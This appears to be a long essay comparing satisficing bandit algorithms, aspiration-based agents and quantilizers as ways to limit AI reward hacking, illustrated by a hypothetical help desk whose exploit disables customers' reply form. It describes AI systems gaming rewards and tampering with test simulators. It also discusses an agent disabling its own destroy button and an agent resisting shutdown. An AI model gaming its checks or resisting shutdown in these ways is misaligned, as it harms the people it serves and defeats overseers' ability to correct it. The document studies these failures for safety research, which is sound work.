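In his introduction to the essay collection *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004), the editor Michael Byron sets out an argument for this position by analogy with morality. Most people think that some acts are morally required and others are admirable but optional. A bystander may be required to call an ambulance, for example, but not to risk their life for a stranger. If rationality also sets a minimum, someone who meets it has done enough, even if a better choice was available.

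Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, replies with a different house sale. Two offers arrive together, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and the seller prefers the larger. Being satisfactory cannot be a reason to choose the smaller offer, because the larger one is satisfactory too. Schmidtz also suspects that Slote's example is appealing because turning down a good offer is risky in real house sales. People formed their intuitions while facing that risk, and they still have those intuitions when the example stipulates that there is no risk.

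Schmidtz treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching, and he thinks its value is purely instrumental. People satisfice in small matters so that their lives as a whole go better. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal has a wine that improves every day. Even the immortal does best to pick some day and drink it, since waiting for the best day means never drinking it. Thompson sampling with infinitely many arms has a similar problem, though it collects some reward while it searches. In Russo and Van Roy's example, the learner satisfices, but its designer optimizes by choosing the tolerance that makes the whole run go best.

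Schmidtz separates satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants. Someone who will settle for nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty is a satisficer with immoderate standards, while a person with modest wants can pursue them by optimizing. If the help desk set its threshold at 0.90, its learner would still be satisficing, but it would accept only D.

This distinction is close to the one between satisficing to learn faster and goal restraint. The help-desk learner that already knows every score is like the seller with two offers. Schmidtz allows that a person may choose the more moderate of two satisfactory options, provided they actually prefer moderation. The analogy with the seller is limited, because the seller would be better off with $210,000, but the help desk's customers would not be better off with D. Slote's critics discuss options whose value the chooser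 has judged correctly. Their argument shows that a threshold is not a reason for restraint, but leaves open whether a faulty proxy reward is.

### Whether faster learning adds to the danger

If satisficing mainly saves trials, it could make AI less safe. Developers could reach strong policies sooner, take on problems with too many options to search, or use the saved trials to aim for a higher threshold. Faster learning also leaves less time to notice that the measured reward no longer matches its purpose.

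But speed alone does not determine which policy a learner reaches. If twice as many customers wrote to the help desk each day and nothing else changed, a learner that would have settled on B would still do so, in half the time. The outcome depends on the threshold, the order in which the learner tries the options, and how it chooses among acceptable ones.

However, a designer who cares only about efficiency will set the threshold without considering exploits. Suppose that one arm in a thousand in Russo and Van Roy's example is a reward exploit that scores almost 1, and that the rest are legitimate. For a run of about 100 trials, their formula gives a tolerance of 0.1. About a hundred legitimate arms are then acceptable for every exploit, so the learner has about a 1% chance of settling on an exploit. For 10,000 trials, the tolerance is 0.01 and the chance is 9%. For a million trials, the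 chance is about 50%. The satisficing learner is under more optimization pressure here than ordinary Thompson sampling, which never settles in this example and pulls an exploit on only one trial in a thousand.

A cautious designer could keep the tolerance at 0.1 for the million-trial run, and the risk would stay at about 1%. The learner would lose about 5% of the available measured reward instead of 0.1%, and a designer who only wants faster learning has no reason to accept that loss.

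## The view that restraint must be built into the goal

Some safety researchers think a designer is right to give up measured reward on purpose by keeping the tolerance at 0.1 for a million-trial run. They expect every measured reward to be wrong somewhere, and an agent that can find its maximum to find the error. A shortage of trials or computing power may keep a learner from finding it for now, but a more capable agent will have plenty of both. These researchers therefore want to change the agent's goal.

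### The case against maximizing

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research founded SatisfIA, a small project on AI agents that do not maximize. Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (2024) argues that a powerful agent can produce a world of very low welfare if it optimizes an objective that is not almost perfectly aligned with welfare. Heitzig expects highly capable agents to arrive soon and is not sure that anyone can stop them from becoming powerful. Welfare theorists have tried for centuries to define welfare and still disagree. Since nobody can write down the right objective, Heitzig concludes that powerful agents should not optimize any objective. Heitzig considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a powerful agent with bad aims can do great harm without optimizing anything.

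One reader objected that the idea of an agent that optimizes nothing is incoherent, since any sufficiently consistent behavior maximizes some function. Heitzig agreed that such a function always exists. Any program maximizes the function that equals 1 for the output the program would produce and 0 for any other output. But this function is defined from the behavior and has no part in choosing it. SatisfIA is concerned with agents that start from a function and search for its maximum.

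Heitzig's argument relies on a more contestable claim, that a nearly right objective can lead to disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which this happens. (Van Roy also worked with Russo on satisficing in bandits.) Their baseline is an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes. Such a robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward is far worse, because it rearranges the world to suit that reward. A real proxy reward carries some information about what the designer wants, so the question is how much it must carry before a very capable agent can safely maximize it.

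In Marklund and colleagues' model, the minimum information a designer must supply is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list. The list has to be long because most of the outcomes on it will turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that a single outcome would take terabytes to specify and that the list would need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more than any designer could supply.

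The conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety, the minimum in the simplest version of the model is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. More might be needed in practice, but the theorem would not rule out a safe proxy. The model also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others or, in an extended version, about outcomes outside its cluster.

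Their example of an electricity grid illustrates the worry. A coding agent earns reward for fewer outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

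Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They consider an agent that starts from a harmless, uninformed way of choosing policies and shifts probability towards policies with a higher proxy reward. A parameter λ, which they call optimization pressure, sets how far it shifts. Some proxy and some level of pressure do better than the uninformed starting point, however little information the designer can convey, provided the uninformed policies are not all equally good. But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, so a designer who already has a proxy cannot learn from it how much pressure to allow.

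### As many apples as possible, at least N, or N on average

SatisfIA gives an agent an aspiration, which is a target value or range, instead of a reward to maximize. Clément Dumas, who worked on the idea as Heitzig's intern, explains it in *Aspiration-based Q-learning* with the example of harvesting apples. A maximizer tries to harvest as many apples as possible, a satisficer tries to harvest at least N, and an aspiring agent tries to harvest N on average.

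Say N is 100, and the agent can pick 90 apples from one tree, 100 from two trees, or 10,000 by stripping every orchard in the district. The maximizer strips the orchards. The satisficer rejects the first plan but accepts either of the others, since both yield at least 100. It might pick from two trees, but only because that plan came up first or took less effort. For the aspiring agent, 90 apples miss the target by 10 and 10,000 miss it by 9,900, so stripping the orchards is by far the worst plan.

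A goal of "at least N" can even favor excess. If the harvest is uncertain and the satisficer tries to be as sure as possible of getting its 100 apples, a plan with an expected harvest of 10,000 is more likely to succeed than one with an expected harvest of 105. Heitzig counts this as maximizing in disguise, because the agent maximizes the probability of success. So when a SatisfIA goal is stated as a probability of success, the user asks for a probability well below 100%.

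Another SatisfIA post, *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, notes that a satisficer "would thus still be happy to maximize". The post uses quantities where more is not better, such as a client's body mass or the global mean temperature. Its main example is a household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep about 5 in reserve. If x apples are left, the household sends its robot butler to buy 21 + (5 − x). With 8 left, the butler is sent for 18, and returning with 50 would be a failure.

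An agent that only has to meet its target on average can do so through extreme outcomes. A butler that brings 36 apples one week and none the next has averaged 18, which may be tolerable if the apples keep. But an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, and given a target for the average temperature, could meet it by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to produce the right average. The post calls this way of meeting an aspiration "catastrophic for safety".

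### An aspiration of 0.70 at the help desk

Suppose the help desk company replaces its threshold of 0.60 with an aspiration of 0.70, and accepts anything from 0.67 to 0.73. Procedure C, with a mean of 0.72, qualifies on its own. Procedure D, which disables the reply form, scores 0.98 and falls well outside the range. Under satisficing regret, D was as good as C, and under ordinary regret it was better.

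An agent that can randomize has other ways to hit 0.70:

| Procedures used | Share of requests | Average score | Share sent to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 29% to B, 71% to C | 0.70 | 0% |
| B and D | 85% to B, 15% to D | 0.70 | 15% |
| A and D | 48% to A, 52% to D | 0.70 | 52% |
| D alone | 100% to D | 0.98 | 100% |

If only the average counts, the mixture of A and D is as good as the mixture of B and C, even though it prevents more than half of the customers from writing back. The aspiration rules out always using D but still allows using it often.

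Dumas's rule for choosing the mixture avoids the worst of this. If no single option hits the target, the agent mixes the closest option above it with the closest option below it. At the help desk these are C and B, so D gets no requests. But without C, the closest option above 0.70 is D, and the rule sends it 15% of requests.

The company also has to set a target that honest work can reach. With an aspiration of 0.95, the same rule would mix C and D and send about 88% of requests to D. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AI agents from gaming their rewards over several steps, lists a similar difficulty for agents that settle for "good enough", which is hard to assess.

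### Choosing among acceptable policies

Many policies can satisfy the same aspiration, so the agent needs some other way to choose between them. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) treats this freedom as an opportunity to make the agent safer.

Their agents can have several aspirations at once. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. These requirements define a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money. The agent must choose a policy whose expected totals fall inside the set, but it never has to decide how many euros an orange is worth.

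For each decision, an agent with one quantity to control first picks a candidate from all the available actions, using any method the designer likes. If that action would make the expected total too high or too low, the agent also picks an action that errs in the opposite direction. It then chooses randomly between the two, giving the first as much probability as it can while keeping the average within the acceptable range. With more quantities, it may need several counteracting actions. Dima and colleagues prove that their method always satisfies an aspiration that is initially achievable, as long as the agent correctly models how its actions change the world.

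The agent applies the safety criteria when it picks its candidates. Dima and colleagues propose measuring disordering potential, which is how unpredictable the agent could make the future after taking an action if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. A procedure that gave the help-desk agent control of the whole customer database would do badly on this measure even if it answered every request well. They also suggest preferring actions close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do the same job.

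Suppose human staff at the help desk choose A for 40% of requests, B for 30%, C for 29.9% and D for 0.1%. At a moderate setting, an agent that picks its candidates by closeness to this default is about 300 times as likely to pick C as D. If it applies the criterion twice as strongly, the ratio rises to about 90,000. The agent becomes just as unlikely to pick D as a counteracting action, so the mixture of A and D hardly ever comes up.

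Dima and colleagues list low variance as a performance criterion, but it would not help here. Each request scores either 0 or 1, so if the agent randomizes separately for each request, every mixture that averages 0.70 has the same variance. A criterion protects customers only if it reflects what is wrong with D.

The agent chooses among actions at random, with each action's probability falling exponentially as its combined penalty on these criteria rises. It does not always take the best-scoring action, because a safety measure is also a proxy and maximizing it could go wrong in the same way.

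### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposed the quantilizer, a design that relies more directly on randomness. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected measured reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that chooses among the actions the person might take.

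Its guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q and rescaling the rest can multiply the probability of an action by at most 1/q. Expected harm is a sum of probabilities multiplied by amounts of harm, so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms the designers did not think of. With q = 0.1, expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times. Taylor also shows that quantilizing achieves the highest expected reward among strategies that limit harm in this way.

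The help-desk staff's choices can serve as the trusted distribution. D ranks highest and makes up 0.1% of these choices, and C ranks next. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore chooses D 1% of the time and C 99% of the time. With q = 0.01 it chooses D 10% of the time, and with q = 0.001 it always chooses D. In each case the agent uses D exactly 1/q times as often as the staff do, which is the most the guarantee allows. A threshold of 0.60 sets no such limit, because a learner that knew the scores and picked at random from B, C and D would use D a third of the time, however rarely the staff use it.

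*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. For example, if managers had been pressing the help-desk staff to improve the score, the staff might already use D for 5% of requests. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then use D half the time.

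The guarantee also does not cover lost benefits. *When to use quantilization* points out that the original result applies where the effects missing from the reward can only be harmful. The intuition is that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but should not forget the ones the teacher often commits. But staff may also do good that the score misses, such as calming an angry customer, and a quantilizer may drop that habit.

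Heitzig doubts that randomness is enough and has told critics of SatisfIA that explicit safety criteria should select the plan. Harmful ways of reaching a goal may be too common for a random choice among acceptable plans to avoid them. Choosing at random among whole plans may also take too much computation when a task has many steps. Dima and colleagues still see some value in randomness because they think a random adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. They combine it with criteria that make suspicious actions less likely.

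Other critics think maximizing is the wrong thing to blame, because an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still fight anyone who could switch it off before it made them. Heitzig replies that a safe system should refuse such a task because it would conflict with other people's goals. That refusal requires a further safeguard, since a system that aims for a set aspiration instead of a maximum could still be given an aspiration of three trillion paperclips.

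### From aspirations to human power

Heitzig's more recent work does give the agent an objective. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that AI systems should increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The agent does not need to know which goals people actually have. A person who can choose freely between two guaranteed outcomes has one bit of power, and one who can choose among eight has three bits. The overall measure gives extra weight to those with the least power.

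The agent maximizes this measure only softly. In the later version of the work, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term human power expected from the action, in bits. An action expected to give people one more bit of power than another is twice as likely if β is 1 and about a thousand times as likely if β is 10. Heitzig and Potham limit β because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and full maximization could push those to undesirable extremes. But a low β makes the agent more likely to take actions that the measure correctly identifies as disempowering.

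This is optimization by Heitzig's earlier standard. The first of the 2024 agenda's "Six Laws of Non-Optimizing" bans optimizing any metric, and Heitzig classed quantilizers as optimizers in the discussion below the agenda. The newer work keeps the reason for restraint but drops that ban. It is theoretical so far and has not been tested on real systems.

Soft maximization also does not fix a faulty objective. Heitzig and Potham analyze an agent that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases, it would disable only the destroy button, because losing the agent permanently would leave the people it helps less powerful. They are not sure whether to call this a defect.

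### What restraint costs

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects both satisficers and quantilizers. DeepMind accepts the intuition behind them, that an agent has to optimize harder to discover a reward exploit than to discover the behavior its designers want. But it objects that these methods restrict an agent's planning on every task, including the many where the reward is fine. It expects them to reduce performance significantly and does not think their benefits will justify the loss. One alternative it describes is to train agents without rewarding them for outcomes beyond a limited time horizon.

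Heitzig answered a similar worry by arguing that an agent that does not maximize need not be weak. When the reward is an imperfect proxy, the highest-scoring policy is usually not the best one for people, so stopping short of the maximum can improve the real result. This is clearly true at the help desk, where C scores 0.26 less than D but is far more useful to customers.

But suppose the company does not know whether D is an exploit or a new procedure that solves nearly every problem. Let C be worth its score of 0.72, and let D be worth 0.98 if it is the new procedure and nothing if it is an exploit. D then has the higher expected value as long as the chance of an exploit is below about 27%. If an exploit also does 1 unit of harm per request, that limit falls to about 13%, and with 100 units of harm it falls to about 0.26%. DeepMind's objection is therefore strong for tasks where exploits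 are rare and mild, but much weaker where one could be catastrophic.

Safety researchers usually describe limited optimization as a sacrifice. MIRI says it reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems, and Marklund and colleagues say that constraining an agent limits the value it can produce. Bandit researchers, by contrast, see satisficing as a way to improve performance, as in Russo and Van Roy's example with infinitely many arms.

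These judgments differ because bandit researchers compare the satisficing learner with one that is still searching for the best arm, while safety researchers compare a restrained agent with one that can already find it. The help desk is in the first situation while it is still comparing B with C, and a threshold of 0.60 saves it requests. Once it knows all four scores, it is in the second situation, and staying with C means giving up measured reward on every request.

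## Which option the learner settles on

With a threshold of 0.60, the help desk could stay with C, but B and D also pass, and the threshold does not determine which of the three the learner will use. Whether customers can write back depends on that choice. Bandit papers tend to treat it as a detail because satisficing regret is the same for every passing arm.

It is easiest to compare the algorithms without noise. Suppose that a single request reveals a procedure's exact mean, but that the learner does not know this and guards against luck as usual. If it takes the procedures in the order A, B, C, D, the outcomes are:

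| Learner | First request to D | Settles on |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 4th | No single procedure, but D gets about 760 of the first 1,000 requests |
| Simple-Sat | 4th | D, from the 5th request |
| Sat-UCB, choosing the highest average | 4th | D, from the 5th request |
| Sat-UCB, choosing the passing procedure that staff use most | 4th | B, from the 5th request |
| SELECT, with UCB1 proposing candidates | 4th | D, in about 99% of runs |
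| First-acceptable rule | Never | B, from the 2nd request |

### Trying everything first

Simple-Sat is Michel and colleagues' name for the simple learner with the 13-unit ceiling. It tries every arm once and then pulls the one with the highest average, or a random arm if no average reaches the threshold. At the help desk, the first four requests give averages of 0.40, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.98. D has the highest average, so it gets every later request.

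UCB1 also comes to favor D, but more slowly. After one pull of each arm, its uncertainty bonus is much larger than the differences between the averages, so it tries D, C, B and A again, in that order, on requests 5 to 8. With Michel and colleagues' version of the bonus, it sends about 240 of the first thousand requests to the other three procedures. The satisficing learner therefore commits to the exploit sooner than UCB1, which looks for the best arm.

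The threshold has very little effect on this result. Simple-Sat would make exactly the same choices with a threshold of 0.30 or 0.95. The threshold determines when it can stop exploring, and from then on it chooses the option with the highest average it has seen.

Real requests score 0 or 1, so chance can affect which option the learner settles on. If D's first request fails, its average is 0, and Simple-Sat will not return to D unless every procedure's average falls below 0.60. The learner may then stay with B or C for good. But D's first request fails only 2% of the time, and an exploit with a very high score is the arm least likely to fail this way.

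Under the first-acceptable rule, the learner rejects A, accepts B and stops, so it never learns that D scores 0.98. The many-armed example in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* uses the same rule. But the protection depends on the order in which the learner tries the procedures. If it shuffled them, D would come before both B and C a third of the time, and the learner would settle on D.

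Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, describe a rule much like Simple-Sat's as the standard form of satisficing, and propose another. Their rule scores each arm by multiplying the number of times the learner has pulled it by the amount by which its average exceeds the threshold. The learner pulls the arm with the highest score. In their example, the threshold is 0.3. One arm has averaged 0.4 over seven pulls and scores 0.7, and another has averaged 0.6 over two pulls and scores 0.6, so the learner stays with the first. The rule is meant to avoid arms that have passed the threshold only by luck, and it favors arms with a long record.

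At the help desk, the procedure the learner settles on under this rule depends on how it begins. A procedure it has never used has a score of zero. If it starts with A, A's score drops to −0.20 and the learner moves on to B, whose score is 0.05 and rises with every request, so it never tries C or D. If it first sends one request to each procedure, D has the highest score, 0.38, and the learner stays with D.

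### A free choice among the arms that pass

Michel and colleagues designed Sat-UCB for cases where the threshold might be out of reach. It also begins by pulling every arm once. On each later trial, it works through three cases:

- If at least one arm's average reaches the threshold, it pulls any such arm.
- If none does, but some arm's average plus its uncertainty bonus reaches the threshold, it pulls one of those arms at random.
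- Otherwise, it does what UCB1 would do.

When the best arm exceeds the threshold, the expected satisficing regret is at most the sum of g + 2/g + 7g/h² over the arms below the threshold, however the learner chooses among the arms that pass. For the help desk, this bound is about 20 units, compared with 13 for Simple-Sat.

The proof, like the one for Simple-Sat, counts pulls of bad arms. In the first case, Sat-UCB can pull A only while A's average is above 0.60 by chance. The expected number of these pulls is at most 2/0.20², or 50, even if the learner picks A whenever it is allowed to. The proof does not count pulls of B, C and D, so the bound holds however the learner divides requests among them.

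This may be the most useful result for safety in the bandit work on satisficing, although Michel and colleagues do not present it that way. A designer can have the learner choose among the passing arms using something other than the reward, such as a human reviewer's judgment or an estimate of side effects, without changing the ceiling. Dima and colleagues make similar use of the freedom that an aspiration leaves, but their agent already has a model of the world, whereas a Sat-UCB learner starts with no knowledge of its arms.

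Suppose the company sets Sat-UCB to use whichever passing procedure its human staff use most. The staff in the earlier example choose A for 40% of requests, B for 30%, C for 29.9% and D for 0.1%. Sat-UCB then sends one request to D in its opening round and, if there is no noise, sends every request from the fifth on to B. This rule requires only that the staff mostly avoided D, not that the company knows what is wrong with it.

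With noise, D would receive a few more requests. All the averages may be below 0.60 for a while, in which case Sat-UCB picks at random among the arms that still look promising. D may also be the only procedure whose average passes, and then the algorithm has to use it. The company could prevent this by removing D from the list. The best remaining procedure would then be C, which exceeds the threshold by only 0.12, and the ceiling on the total shortfall would still be fixed but would rise from about 20 units to about 107. So the result allows a free choice among acceptable options, but a veto makes the learning problem harder.

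Michel and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among the passing arms. The first picks the arm with the highest average, and the second applies UCB1 to them. The third makes an interval around each arm's average by adding and subtracting the uncertainty bonus, then picks the arm with the largest share of its interval above the threshold. The third rule worked best. Their twenty-arm test used means from 0 to 0.95 and a threshold of 0.80, with results averaged over 100 runs.

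"Best" here refers to satisficing regret. The paper reports ordinary regret only for thresholds that no arm reaches, so it does not show whether a rule tended to settle on an arm with a mean of 0.80 or one with 0.95. On the noise-free help desk, all three rules favor D. The interval rule picks D because D's average is farthest above the threshold, and each request to D narrows its interval, which makes the rule favor D more strongly. The UCB1 rule returns to B and C now and then but sends most requests to D. The proof allows the designer to choose B, but none of the rules in the experiments would settle on B, because they all use only the reward.

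The proof also does not cover Sat-UCB+, the version that did best in the experiments. Sat-UCB+ leaves out the random step and follows UCB1 whenever no option's average meets the threshold. Michel and colleagues could not prove a fixed ceiling for it, and they thank a reviewer for finding an error in an earlier proof for essentially this algorithm. A designer who wants both the guarantee and the free choice has to use the slower version.

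Another approach is to measure the harm and set a separate threshold for it. Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, study learners with several objectives in order of priority. One of their algorithms keeps regret below a fixed limit when each objective has its own satisfaction level. The help desk could require that at least 90% of customers can still reply, and D would then fail outright. But the company would only know to measure this if it already suspected the exploit. Choosing by staff use doesn't require that suspicion, though it offers less protection if the staff have bad habits.

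### An optimizer inside the learner

Simple-Sat and Sat-UCB both try every arm, which is impractical with millions of options and impossible with a continuous range, such as prices. Feng and colleagues designed SELECT for such problems, so it uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to search for candidates.

With a finite number of arms, round i of SELECT begins by running the ordinary algorithm for 4^i trials. SELECT then picks one of those trials at random and takes the arm pulled on it as the candidate. It pulls the candidate another 4^i times to build up a record, then keeps pulling it as long as its average reward minus a margin for error is at least S. After n pulls, the margin is √(4 log n / n). When the candidate fails this test, the next round starts.

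Suppose UCB1 is the ordinary algorithm at the noise-free help desk. No procedure can pass in the first three rounds, because even after 64 pulls the margin is 0.51, which leaves D with a cautious estimate of only 0.47. In the fourth round the margin shrinks to 0.29, so D can pass but C and B still can't. UCB1 sends about 58% of that round's requests to D, so SELECT has about a 58% chance of drawing D as the candidate, and any other candidate fails. In the fifth round D is still the only procedure that can pass, and its chance of being the candidate rises to about 76%. C cannot pass until the sixth round or B until the seventh, and by then nearly all of UCB1's requests go to D. Overall, SELECT settles on D about 99% of the time.

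The search for candidates is partly responsible, because UCB1 seeks the highest reward. The strict test also contributes, since it gives arms far above the threshold a head start of several rounds. Feng and colleagues made the test strict so that a bad candidate would last only about one more pull, on average, once testing begins. They mention that a more lenient test could drop a candidate only when its average plus the margin falls below S.

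The lenient test would lower the learner's overall chance of settling on D from 99% to a little over a third. UCB1 sends one request to each procedure in the first round, so all four are equally likely to become the first candidate, and if that is B, C or D, the learner would keep it for good. But if the first candidate is A, the learner keeps it for about 650 requests before the evidence is strong enough to reject it, and loses about 130 units. The strict test avoids nearly all of that loss, and in doing so makes the exploit almost certain.

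SELECT also lacks Sat-UCB's free choice. Its guarantee requires the ordinary algorithm's regret, measured against the best arm, to grow more slowly than the number of trials. At the help desk the best arm is D, so an algorithm that proposed only B and C would not qualify unless the company removed D from the problem.

This matters beyond one algorithm because the same design is now used for harder problems. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) deals with learners with a limited budget of resources, and its rounds have the same three stages: a run of a reward-seeking learner, a period of forced sampling, and a confidence test. Trying every arm becomes less practical as the number of options grows, and this design replaces it with a search that favors high reward. More options also make it more likely that some are exploits.

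### When the first-acceptable rule is a quantilizer

The first-acceptable rule is more closely connected to goal restraint than the other algorithms are, because under certain conditions it produces exactly the same choices as a quantilizer. The derivation below is based on the definitions of the two rules and is not taken from the papers above.

Suppose a learner draws options one at a time from a trusted distribution. Each draw is independent of the others, so the same option can come up again. The learner measures the option's expected reward exactly and keeps the first one that reaches S. Write P(a) for the probability of drawing option a, and q for the probability that a draw meets the threshold. To keep a passing option a on the third draw, for example, the learner has to reject two draws, each with probability 1 − q, and then draw a. Adding up all the draws on which this could happen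 gives

probability of keeping a = P(a) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = P(a)/q.

The learner never keeps an option below the threshold. Its choices follow the trusted distribution restricted to its top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a quantilizer the same way, except that it adds a provision for an action that straddles the cut-off. The learner keeps no option more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution would produce it, so the quantilizer's limit on expected harm applies here too.

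Suppose one draw in twenty meets the threshold, so q = 0.05, and an option from the trusted distribution does 0.001 units of harm per use on average. The option the learner keeps then has an expected harm of at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 units per use. The search takes twenty draws on average.

Bits give another way to express the optimization pressure. Cutting a range of options in half is one bit of selection, so keeping the top twentieth is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the kept option's distribution and the trusted one.)

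If the help desk draws each procedure as often as its staff choose it, B, C and D together come up 60% of the time, so q is 0.6. The learner then settles on D once in 600 times and on B or C the rest of the time. When it takes the procedures in random order, it settles on D one time in three. The difference comes entirely from the distribution it draws from.

One of MIRI's objections to satisficing is that an agent might meet its threshold by building a maximizer and letting it do the work. This derivation helps to answer that objection. A quantilizer would rarely delegate in this way if its trusted distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. The same holds for a first-acceptable learner that draws from such a distribution, since its chance of delegating is at most 1/q times the chance under that distribution. Simple-Sat has no such protection because it would routinely try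 delegating once. If the maximizer then earned the highest reward, Simple-Sat would keep using it.

The designer of a quantilizer chooses q directly, while the designer of a first-acceptable learner chooses S and may not know what q will be. If the help desk raises its threshold from 0.60 to 0.90, only D passes, and q drops from 0.6 to 0.001. The learner then draws about a thousand times on average and always ends up with D.

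Limiting the number of draws prevents this. If the learner can draw at most n times, its chance of keeping option a is at most n × P(a), whatever the threshold. With a limit of twenty draws and a threshold of 0.90, it would find D about 2% of the time. Otherwise it would find nothing acceptable, and the company could hand the request to a person.

### Where the connection fails

The derivation requires independent draws from the trusted distribution, but most practical methods steer the search towards high reward. For example, SELECT draws D as its candidate 58% of the time in the fourth round, while the staff choose D for one request in a thousand.

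A rule that appears to take the first acceptable option can also steer the search. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* gives the example of a website with an enormous number of advertisements, each with a set of yes-or-no features, such as bright colors or a picture of a celebrity. The satisficing choice is the first ad that is good enough among those with the *best* combination of features. If misleading pictures draw the most clicks, every ad in that group will have one. Suppose there are ten features, the ads are spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations, and one ad in ten is good enough. A plain first-acceptable rule multiplies the probability of choosing any ad by at most ten, which is 3.3 bits of selection. When the features are chosen first, the factor is about 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

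Trying every option at the start removes the guarantee. Carey proves that if a strategy can take an action that the trusted distribution never takes, there is no limit to how badly the strategy might do. People's behavior contains no evidence about how much harm such an action might cause.

Noise weakens the guarantee less, but it can greatly increase the pressure. Suppose an option a passes a noisy test with probability p(a), and let r be the overall share of draws that pass. The chance of keeping option a is then P(a) × p(a)/r. Since p(a) is at most 1, this chance is still no more than 1/r times P(a). But r can be far smaller than the share of options that are actually good enough.

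For example, the help desk might, to be careful, accept a procedure only after ten successes in a row. D passes this test 82% of the time, C about 4% and B about 1%. If the learner draws procedures as often as the staff use them and runs a fresh test each time, only about 1.6% of draws pass, and it settles on D about 5% of the time. With an exact test, it would settle on D only 0.17% of the time, so the demanding test makes the exploit thirty times as likely. The demanding test does achieve the company's aim of avoiding accepting A by mistake, since A is accepted in only about 0.3% of cases.

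The trusted distribution may also be wrong. A system that learns it from records has only a sample of what people do, and may imitate that sample imperfectly. Carey notes that either problem can compromise the guarantee in practice. Rare actions are the hardest to estimate and matter the most here. If the learner's model of the staff gives D a probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, the learner will settle on D about ten times as often.

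The search itself can also do harm. In theory, a quantilizer already knows the expected reward of each action and acts once, while a bandit learner has to test options first. In the example with q = 0.05, the search takes twenty draws on average, each with an expected harm of 0.001. If one use is enough to judge an option, the whole search does 0.02 units of harm on average, including the first use of the option it keeps. This is no more than the limit for a single later use, so the trials add little harm.

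In practice, the learner has to use an option more than once to test it. If it needs a hundred requests to judge each option, the expected harm of the search rises to 2 units. Shorter tests do less harm, but the learner makes more mistakes about which options pass. In SELECT's fourth round, the candidate receives 256 requests before the test begins, and more than half the time that candidate is D.

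## What happens when the threshold is unreachable, uncertain or rising

So far, the help desk has had a fixed threshold that at least one procedure meets. A real company may set a threshold that no procedure meets, want to be sure that a procedure meets it before relying on that procedure, or raise it as results improve. Any of these can turn a learner that accepts "good enough" into one that looks for the maximum.

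### A target that no option meets

Suppose the company asks for 7% more than D's score of 0.98 and sets the threshold at 1.05, without noticing that no procedure can average more than 1 because each request scores 0 or 1. Satisficing regret then grows in proportion to the number of requests whatever the learner does, because even D falls short by an average of 0.07 per request. Michel and colleagues therefore judge a learner in this case by ordinary regret, and they designed Sat-UCB to do well on that measure too.

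When no arm's average reward reaches the threshold, Sat-UCB picks at random among the arms whose optimistic estimates (average plus uncertainty bonus) reach it. Sat-UCB switches to UCB1 once no optimistic estimate reaches the threshold. The bonus is √(2 log f(t) / n), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm, t is the number of trials, and f(t) = 1 + t log² t.

On the noise-free help desk, A stays in contention only while its bonus is at least 0.65, so the learner soon loses interest in it. D needs a bonus of only 0.07 and stays in contention far longer. The approximate numbers of requests are:

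| Requests so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 | 135 | 198 | 616 |
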